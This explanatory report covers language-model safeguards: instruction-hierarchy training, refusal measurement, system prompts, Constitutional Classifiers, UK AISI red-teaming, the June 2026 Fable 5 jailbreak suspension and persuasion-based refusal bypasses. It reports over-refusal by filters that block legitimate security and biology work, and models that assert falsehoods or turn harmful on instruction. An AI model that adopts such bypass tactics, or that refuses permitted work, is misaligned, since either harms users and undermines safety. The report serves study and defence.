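In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published an early method for training models to put higher-ranking instructions ahead of lower-ranking ones, and tried it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They generated training examples that taught the model to follow both instructions when they were compatible, and to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one when they conflicted. The trained model also resisted kinds of attack absent from its training, although it sometimes ignored harmless instructions too.

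Tests in 2025 showed that the result was still unreliable. IHEval contains 3,538 test items, many of which have conflicting instructions of different rank. The best open-weight model in the original study resolved only 48% of these conflicts correctly. Mu and colleagues built tests and training data from the system prompts of real assistants. Training on realistic examples helped considerably, but no technique they tried made models follow their system prompts reliably.

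Models have improved since then, at least at resisting instructions that outsiders hide in web pages and emails, the text with the lowest authority. Anthropic (2026) reports results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government testing bodies. The chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 83.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 7.1% for its successor, Haiku 5.5, and 1.0% for the larger Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5 was still weak when it operated a computer through the screen, and attackers succeeded 24.4% of the time in those tasks. The benchmark measures whether a model ignores outsiders, which is easier to define than when it should side with an operator against a user.

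Obedience to the system prompt also has a drawback: the more closely a model follows operators, the more its behavior depends on what they write. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, complied more often than other recent Claude models when a system prompt asked it to assert a falsehood it judged low in harm.

### Recognising harm or just refusing more

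A prompt that raises the refusal rate on harmful requests may have made the model better at telling them from harmless ones, or it may have made the model refuse more of both. Signal detection theory separates these effects. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and FA, for false alarms, the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

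The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model that refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones therefore has a d' of about 2 and a c of 0.

Discriminability (d') measures how well the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and is zero if the model refuses both equally often. The response criterion (c) measures the model's overall tendency not to refuse, so a lower c means more refusals of both safe and unsafe requests.

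Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these measures to 13 models. Ten were open-weight models, and the others were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers kept the requests fixed and changed only the system prompt. They wrote eight families of prompts, each built around one priority:

- answer the user directly
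- refuse requests that may enable harm
- ask for clarification when the user's intent is unclear
- answer only when there is enough evidence
- follow higher-ranking instructions over lower-ranking ones
- ignore instructions inside quoted or retrieved text
- give safe, limited help when full help would be unsafe
- treat harmful text as material to classify or transform

Each family came in three levels of clarity. Vague prompts named the priority, explicit prompts stated when it applied, and the clearest prompts added a fallback for doubtful cases. Each level had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts. The open-weight models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. An AI grader then sorted the responses by type without seeing the request or the prompt.

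The researchers summarised the effects with partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after excluding what the other factors explain. The figures in a column therefore need not add up to 1.

| Factor | Effect on discriminability (d') | Effect on willingness to refuse (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | .914 | .942 |
| Prompt family | .080 | .286 |
| Prompt clarity | .014 (not significant) | .188 |

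The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt for both measures. Prompts had a small effect on discriminability (d') that varied from model to model. Prompts that emphasised direct answers gave an average d' of 2.46, against 2.25 for prompts that emphasised evidence. The effect on willingness to refuse was larger and more consistent. Average c, which is lower when models refuse more readily, fell from .553 under the "answer" prompts to .302 under the "refuse" prompts, and it fell in all 13 models. Clearer prompts also lowered c, from .506 for the vague ones to .363 for those with a fallback, while d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

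#### What a change in c does to refusals

To see what such a shift means in practice, hold d' at 2.36, the average under vague prompts, and turn the formulas round:

H = Φ(d'/2 − c) and FA = Φ(−d'/2 − c),

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a share. With c at .553, the model refuses about 73% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones. With c at .302, it refuses about 81% and 7%.

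Whether the lower c is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe requests are. If 100 requests in 10,000 are unsafe, the lower c stops about eight more of them but raises needless refusals from about 410 to about 690. Real products would probably refuse fewer safe requests, because many of the safe requests in these tests contain alarming words, which are rare in ordinary requests.

A better model refuses more unsafe requests and fewer safe ones. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, had a d' of 3.02. At a c of .553, that corresponds to refusing about 83% of unsafe requests and 2% of safe ones.

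Prompts also changed what models did instead of refusing. Clarifying questions made up 47.4% of responses under the "clarify" prompts and 32.3% under the others. Prompts that asked for safe, limited help raised the share of responses offering it from 2.77% to 6.75%. Gupta and Tanwisuth conclude that a prompt makes the intended behavior more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

#### Limits of the study

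Because of the cost, the researchers tested GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 each of the requests used for these measures, at low reasoning effort. When they compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, only eight of which were unsafe, prompt family still had more effect on c (.215) than on d' (.060). The result was similar for the ten open-weight models alone (.360 and .063). The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the scores for individual leading models.

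The formulas count only refusals, so a model that answers an unsafe request with a safe alternative scores the same as one that supplies the harmful content. A prompt that encourages safe alternatives could therefore appear to weaken protection. The grader, a small Llama model, also often missed these answers. It agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105 responses overall, but on only five of the 27 that the person labelled as safe help.

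The study's prompts were a few sentences long and each set one priority, while Anthropic's prompt is thousands of words long and includes rules for specific harms. None of the study's prompts told a model to ignore safety, and even the "answer" family mostly allowed models to refuse harmful requests. The results therefore can't show how much a full commercial prompt protects users or how much damage a hostile one could do. The large effect of model choice partly reflects the range of models in the study, from a 4-billion-parameter model to the leading commercial ones.

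### The case for the system prompt as a safeguard

Anthropic's tests are closer to real product conditions. The company ran the same models without a system prompt and with its consumer app's system prompt, leaving its other production safeguards off both times. Each cell below gives the result without the prompt and then with it.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | Self-harm conversations handled well | Child-safety conversations handled well |
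|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% | 60% → 94% | 84% → 100% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% | 69% → 90% | 86% → 99% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% | 63% → 90% | 88% → 96% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% | 58% → 100% | 88% → 98% |

The prompt made the most difference in long conversations about self-harm. Fable 5.1 made at least one serious mistake in 40% of these conversations without the prompt and in 6% with it. The tests were small, with margins of error of up to 14 percentage points, but all four models improved by more than 20 points.

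The results for single requests fit Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding. Every model refused more harmless requests with the prompt. If a safe response to a harmful request counts as a refusal, Opus 5's d' barely changed, from 4.9 to 4.8, while its c fell from .66 to .21. Sonnet 5's d' rose slightly, from 4.4 to 4.6, and its c fell from .34 to −.12.

A change that mostly moves the refusal boundary (c) can still be worth making. When a model already separates harmful from harmless requests very well, few harmless requests lie near the boundary, so moving it adds few wrong refusals. With the prompt, Opus 5 failed on 1.46% of harmful requests instead of 3.66%, and it refused fewer than four additional harmless requests per thousand.

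A system prompt is also easy to change, and a change takes effect for every user of the app at once, so a provider can respond quickly to events. Willison points out that Anthropic's ban on reproducing lyrics appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company over lyrics in its training data, and he doubts this was a coincidence.

#### The Grok incidents

Two incidents in 2025 showed that changing a system prompt can quickly do harm. In February, the prompt for xAI's Grok included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's owner, of spreading misinformation. In a post that Willison reproduced, Igor Babuschkin of xAI said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. In May, after another change, which xAI called unauthorized, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in replies to X users who had not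 asked about it. xAI responded by publishing its prompts.

In July, Grok produced a series of antisemitic posts. In its explanation, xAI quoted a prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this text did not appear in xAI's published prompt history, so outsiders could not have spotted it there beforehand.

#### Instructions to disregard wellbeing

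HumaneBench deliberately tested the effect of harmful instructions. Building Humane Technology, a group that promotes technology designed around users' wellbeing, released the benchmark in November 2025. The group gave about 15 models 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. It tested the models with their default settings, with instructions to put the user's wellbeing first, and with instructions to disregard it.

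In HumaneBench, every model scored better when told to prioritize wellbeing, and about two-thirds switched to actively harmful behavior when told to disregard it. HumaneBench covers qualities such as honesty and respect for the user's attention as well as safety, so these results aren't refusal rates. But they suggest that a malicious or careless operator could undo much of a model's protective behavior with a few sentences.

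### The case against treating it as the main safeguard

The HumaneBench result also shows how much depends on the model. A few models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept their protective behavior under the same instructions that made most of the others harmful. Because the instructions were the same, the difference must come from the models, most likely from their training. The Grok incidents are also limited as evidence, because they show that a bad prompt can cause harm but not that the ordinary prompt had been preventing it.

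Like Fable 5.1, the other three Claude models in the table handled most single harmful requests safely without a prompt. A prompt does not always help. On election misuse, such as spreading false information about how to vote, Haiku 5.5 behaved appropriately in 99% of long conversations without the app's prompt and 98% with it. The older Haiku 4.5 dropped from 93% without the prompt to 87% with it. Haiku 5.5 also responded safely to all the single harmful requests about elections without the prompt, so the prompt could not improve that result, and it did equally well with it. The same kind of prompt can still strongly affect style. In Anthropic's results on political balance, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of its answers without the prompt and 60.2% with it.

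The large improvement on self-harm can be read as a warning about the model, because a business that builds a counselling product on Fable 5.1 without writing safety instructions would start from 60% rather than 94%, before counting any other safeguards. Anthropic encourages developers who use its API to add their own safety instructions, but part of the protection then depends on people who may not know which instructions are needed. Anthropic has run its evaluations of self-harm conversations without the system prompt to see more clearly how the model itself behaves.

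The prompts that Meta and DeepSeek use on their own services don't carry over to downloaded copies of their models.

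## Filters, account checks and staged access

A filter uses a separate classifier to determine whether an exchange may continue, so unlike a system prompt, it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Account checks determine who can use a model and which filters apply to them.

### Training a filter from written rules

Anthropic calls its main filters Constitutional Classifiers. Like Constitutional AI, they start from written principles, but these define which content a filter should allow or block. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic turns the rules into a filter in four steps:

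1. Claude writes a large number of requests and answers for each kind of content in the rules.
2. Anthropic varies these examples, for instance by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. It adds a fixed set of harmless requests from a contractor, so that the filter doesn't learn to block too much.
4. It trains the classifiers on the whole collection.

When attackers find a new method, Anthropic can revise the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filter without changing the main model.

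Anthropic tested an early version of the filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, including many of the most effective attacks known at the time. Without the filters, 86% of the attempts succeeded, so the model's own safety training stopped only 14%. With the filters, 4.4% succeeded.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get past the filters and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on this. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers, because an automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough. Someone planning a real attack would have to find that out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters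 unchanged all week, although in a real product it could have retrained them and investigated people who kept triggering them.

The filters increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

### Cheap checks for all traffic, expensive checks for a little

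Anthropic's earlier filter checked requests and answers separately, so it could miss answers that are recognisable as harmful only beside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that checks both together while the model is still writing. This change alone cut the rate of serious vulnerabilities by about half, but it increased the compute needed for filtering by 50%.

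To reduce the cost, Anthropic split the work into two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the model's own activations. For each token, the probe calculates

z = w · a + b,

where a is the list of activations from every layer, w is a list of weights learned in training, and b is a constant. A higher z means that harmful content is more likely. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

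The probe was harder to train than to run because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score the answer token by token, and a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. The researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger the filter. In training, they also gave the most weight to the parts of an answer with the highest harm scores, so the probe could give a harmless opening a low score. More jailbreaks got through when they left out both adjustments.

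If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a stronger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination works better than either part because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. A false alarm from the probe adds only a little computing, since the classifier can still let the exchange through. Anthropic can therefore set the probe's threshold low.

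OpenAI's biology filter also works in stages. The first stage checks whether a conversation is about biology, while the first stage of Anthropic's filter looks directly for harmful exchanges. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also added classifiers that use the model's activations to detect cyber abuse.

#### What the tests found

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each answer had to contain at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

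| Design | Computing cost (earlier version = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, separate checks | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then stronger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers attacked the final design for an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail.

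These counts are small. If the final design were no better than the earlier version, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between rounds. Results also depend on who does the testing. In the round for the two-stage design without a probe, no paid participant found a jailbreak for all eight questions, but experts outside that programme found universal ones with considerable effort and automated tools.

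The reduction in computing is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

#### What a 0.05% refusal rate means

In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, about 55,000 of every million harmless exchanges would get a second check and about 500 would be needlessly refused. At the 0.38% rate reported in 2025, there would have been 3,800 needless refusals.

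Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop. The table shows a smaller improvement because the researchers' rebuilt copy of the earlier version refused only 0.073% of queries. Refusals fell by about a third compared with that copy, and both intermediate designs refused even fewer queries.

Most of a filter's alarms can be false even if it rarely flags harmless requests. Suppose that 20 people among a million users seek help with weapons, each user sends one request, and the filter catches all 20. It would also block about 500 harmless requests, so only about 4% of the blocked requests would be dangerous. A provider that closed accounts after a single alarm would mostly punish innocent users.

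### Which harms the filters cover

The tests above concerned only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it extended its classifiers to cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competitor). The launch post does not list fraud, self-harm or harassment among the subjects that cause a request to be sent to another model. For those, users depend more on safety training, the system prompt and any other monitoring the provider runs.

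According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. The filter blocks the first two groups, which include ransomware and malware but also penetration testing, in which companies pay specialists to attack their own systems. Many of the people whose requests it blocks are therefore doing legitimate work.

Anthropic also blocks some requests it considers probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. If the filter makes a small mistake, the request it lets through is more likely to be a harmless one near the boundary than a dangerous one. Fable 5 had a much wider margin than earlier models. At launch, its filters sent at least one request to the older Opus 4.8 in just under 5% of sessions. A session may contain many queries, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries. Fable 5's filters also cover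 far more subjects.

Biology had the widest margin, and the classifier at first blocked almost every question. Anthropic then rewrote the rules with advice from experts, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. People can now ask Fable 5 about lab results and symptoms, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 is unsuitable for most professional biology.

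Users can object to a filter only if they know it exists. Anthropic initially hid a Fable 5 safeguard on requests about developing advanced language models, reasoning that attackers can study a visible safeguard, so a hidden one can be narrower and still work. After criticism, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and said, in a statement that Willison reproduced, that hiding it had been the wrong trade-off.

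### What the UK institute found

Anthropic designed and ran most of those tests itself. The UK AI Security Institute attacks safeguards from several companies, usually with their cooperation. By the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the testers obtained prohibited answers almost as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

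An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse on one leading system, and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, on another released six months later. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

The 40-fold difference comes from two systems, so it doesn't establish a trend for the whole industry. The first tester also used a publicly known weakness, and the time someone else had spent discovering it wasn't counted, while the second tester had to develop a new jailbreak. But a weakness that anyone can look up is a serious problem, and the later system no longer had one that the tester could use so easily.

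Protection also varies by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the time needed to find a jailbreak as about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies leads the institute's red team, which plays the attacker. Companies have built extra filters for biology, where the possible harm is greatest, and some of these filters don't protect other subjects. A subject with few harmless uses is also easier to block without annoying ordinary users. In some cases the testers needed no jailbreak because the system answered a malicious request.

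A more capable model is not necessarily better protected. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. It found an R² of 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. It attributes the rest mostly to the effort companies put into building and testing their defences. A more capable model may even be easier to attack if the filter used with it has not improved as well.

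The institute's work in 2026 supports the same conclusion. In February, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, a New York Times report, published in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), described how Davies' team had obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. That is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for subjects other than biology, so cybersecurity may now be better defended too. The institute also made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief pre-launch test.

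The institute still sees a use for safeguards. Developing a model of any given ability gets cheaper over time, so someone will eventually offer a similar model without protection. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay that point, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. The institute calls this delay an adaptation buffer.

### Account suspension, age and identity

Since skilled attackers can eventually get past every filter tested so far, a provider also has to limit how long they can keep trying. Filters can help identify these attackers. A user who triggers a filter once is probably innocent, but the provider should investigate one who triggers it 50 times in an evening.

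Anthropic stores Fable conversations for 30 days, including those from business customers and those that go through other companies' cloud services, so that it can detect attacks spread over many separate requests. A filter that reads one exchange at a time might miss these. Anthropic says it deletes almost all of the data afterwards, doesn't use it for training, and logs every time a person views it. OpenAI has also worked on making its safeguards take account of several conversations together.

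The effect of suspending accounts can be estimated with a small extension of the formula for repeated attempts. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and q the chance that a failed attempt leads to suspension. The chance of success before the account closes is

p / (p + q − pq).

If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding (p) and a 10% chance of getting the account suspended (q), an attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before suspension. Without suspension, the chance would be 64% after 50 attempts and would keep rising. But an attacker who can open five accounts, one after another, has about a 60% chance. Suspension therefore works best when new accounts are hard to get.

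Identity checks can make it harder for attackers to get access. A provider may ask for a phone number, a payment card, an official document or proof of employment. Each check excludes some attackers but also puts off legitimate users, and it requires the provider to hold more personal data. Consumer services usually know too little about their users to enforce detailed rules about who may use them. When the US government ordered Anthropic to exclude foreigners in June 2026, the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

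Age checks involve a similar compromise. A service can accept the date of birth a user enters, which is easy to fake; estimate age from how the person uses the product, which can mistake adults for minors and minors for adults; or ask for a document, which is intrusive. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra applies its limits for teenagers more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that improvement can't help a 15-year-old whom the service has classified as an adult.

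### One model under different safeguards

Providers also use identity checks to give some users more access. In a trusted-access programme, the provider vets an organisation or professional and then removes particular filters for them. This partly solves the problem of filters blocking legitimate work that looks dangerous, since a filter can't determine from the text alone whether a request to test a network comes from its owner or an attacker.

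In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It offered Fable 5 to the public with its new classifiers, and Mythos 5 to the members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It also planned to offer selected biology researchers the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity ones still in place. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, warns them to plan for refused requests with Fable 5 because, unlike Mythos 5, it includes classifiers that can decline a request.

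Comparing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights, comes close to a controlled experiment on filters. With the cybersecurity classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking. Mythos 5 had the strongest hacking ability of any model at the time, according to Anthropic. The tests involved no attempt to get around the filters, so they measure only responses to direct requests.

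Attacks on Fable 5 were also less successful than attacks on earlier models. Before launch, people in a public programme that paid for jailbreaks spent more than 1,000 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak. An outside partner tried single harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, GPT-6 Astra could help with defensive tasks such as secure code review at launch, but its safeguards blocked it from creating exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. OpenAI planned to let trusted users do more advanced work through a programme called Daybreak.

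Unlike releasing separate models, staged access leaves the restricted abilities in the public product, behind filters. Anyone who gets past those filters may reach what the provider meant to reserve for vetted partners. That possibility led to a confrontation with the US government three days after Fable 5's release.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. By Thursday night, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's major investors, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon called administration officials about it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted the government. A source at Anthropic told Axios that on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and mentioned a national security threat without giving details.

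Anthropic did not withdraw the models. At 5:21 that afternoon, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that placed both under export controls. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic would need a licence to provide the models outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company couldn't tell which users were foreign, it switched both models off for everyone that night.

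#### The government's concern

Fortune (2026) reported that officials believed the jailbreak gave access to dangerous hacking abilities. One official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems, and that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Some of the concern was about China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* raised the possibility that China could copy the model through distillation.

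The administration also objected to Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had warned the company about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company's conduct had destroyed trust.

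#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the finding as a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and that no company could release a new model if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

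Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask, and that defenders need AI models to answer such questions to keep up with attackers.

Other government agencies had not reviewed the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that it hadn't needed their review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

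#### How access returned

Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent the next two weeks examining the report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

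The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extremely strong.

On June 26 the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to report serious jailbreaks promptly. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

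### What makes a jailbreak serious

The two sides were partly judging different things. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced and found that weaker models could do the same. The officials focused on the fact that the model behind the filter could do much more, and that someone had got past part of the protection within days. One gap doesn't show that the whole filter has failed, though the same method might still produce a more serious result.

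The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of how severe this jailbreak was. Anthropic's comparison with other models is specific, and Moussouris reached a similar view after reading the report, although Anthropic had chosen to consult her. The government has not published an equally detailed technical case. It is less clear whether Anthropic responded responsibly before the order, because accounts of the private conversations conflict.

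Anthropic distinguishes three levels of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak works only on requests in or near the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. The company classifies every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor. Outsiders don't always accept its classifications. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker announced a separate jailbreak shortly after launch, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one.

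To settle such arguments, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposes four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
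- **Discoverability:** how easily other people could find or obtain it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low for capability gain and breadth. It might score higher for ease, since Anthropic's own officials told the government it was relatively simple. The overall score would depend on how the scale weights the criteria, and a government worried about foreign attackers might choose different weights from a company that wants to keep its product available.

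A shared scale would at least make it easier to see where the disagreement lies. It would also help companies decide how quickly to act, and Anthropic has promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. The newer filters raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

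## How stated purpose, persuasion and long conversations weaken refusals

Users can sometimes get past a model's refusal without a technical jailbreak, by giving a respectable reason, applying social pressure or just continuing the conversation.

### What a model can know about the person asking

A toxicologist, a crime novelist and a poisoner might ask the same question about a poison, and the same answer would help all three. Unless the provider gives the model information about the account, the model can tell them apart only by what they say in the conversation, which it can't verify.

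A decision to answer therefore applies to everyone who might send the same message. Let p be the share of those people who intend harm, B the benefit of helping one legitimate user, and L the extra harm that results from helping one malicious user. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − p) × B > p × L.

If one person in 10,000 intends harm, answering is worthwhile unless the harm from answering that person is more than 9,999 times the average benefit to each of the others. The harm is probably far less than that for a question about mixing household cleaners, but it could be far more for a step in making a biological weapon.

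A stated purpose should affect whether a model refuses only if it changes the probability that the user intends harm. Admitting harmful intent raises that probability sharply, because few legitimate users would do it. But an attacker can claim good intent as easily as anyone else. Suppose half of legitimate users mention their purpose and every attacker invents a good one. Someone who states a good purpose is then about twice as likely to be an attacker as the average person asking. If a model refuses less often when given a good reason, the attackers it stops will mostly be those who don't think to give one.

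### Claims of research

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports how much a stated purpose changes AI models' responses to requests for help with terrorism. The London-based non-profit collected nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, roughly 90 from each. Each request had one of three stated purposes: openly harmful, neutral with no specific harm mentioned, or research. Every test was a single question in English, with no jailbreak and no second attempt.

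The models complied with 17% of requests when the tester stated an openly harmful purpose, and with 42% when the tester claimed to be doing research and left the technical content unchanged.

Of the responses, 57% were full refusals and 15% were hedged compliance. A grader that read only the opening objection could therefore have counted up to 72% as refusals. By the organisation's own comparison, about a third of the responses gave more help than a web search would.

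Refusals also depended on the subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms. They helped with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security (avoiding detection). Many people have good reasons to ask about privacy and security, so models should refuse those questions less often than questions about bombs. That doesn't explain the low refusal rate for improvised chemical weapons, which more likely reflects developers training their models mainly on the most recognisable threats.

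These averages come mostly from open-weight models, which made up 23 of the 27 tested, so they don't describe the best-known consumer assistants. The other four were closed. Two of the open-weight models were stripped models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Leaving those two out would reduce the share of responses that weren't full refusals from 43% to about 39%, assuming every model answered the same number of questions. The remaining models differed widely. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's Claude were the safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind, and two models from the French company Mistral were the weakest.

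Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative minimum because real users can ask again. The pilot covered only 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse the organisation has identified, so the average could rise or fall as it adds the rest. All the requests were harmful, so the pilot can't show how many real researchers a less trusting model would turn away.

### Persuasion techniques from psychology

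A user can also pressure a model without giving a reason for the request. Researchers at the Wharton business school and elsewhere, including the psychologist Robert Cialdini, tested whether techniques that influence people also work on language models. They used the seven principles of persuasion that Cialdini popularised, such as deference to authority and a sense of shared identity.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for their preliminary study *Call Me A Jerk*. They asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. It complied with 33.3% of ordinary requests and 72.0% of requests that used a persuasion technique.

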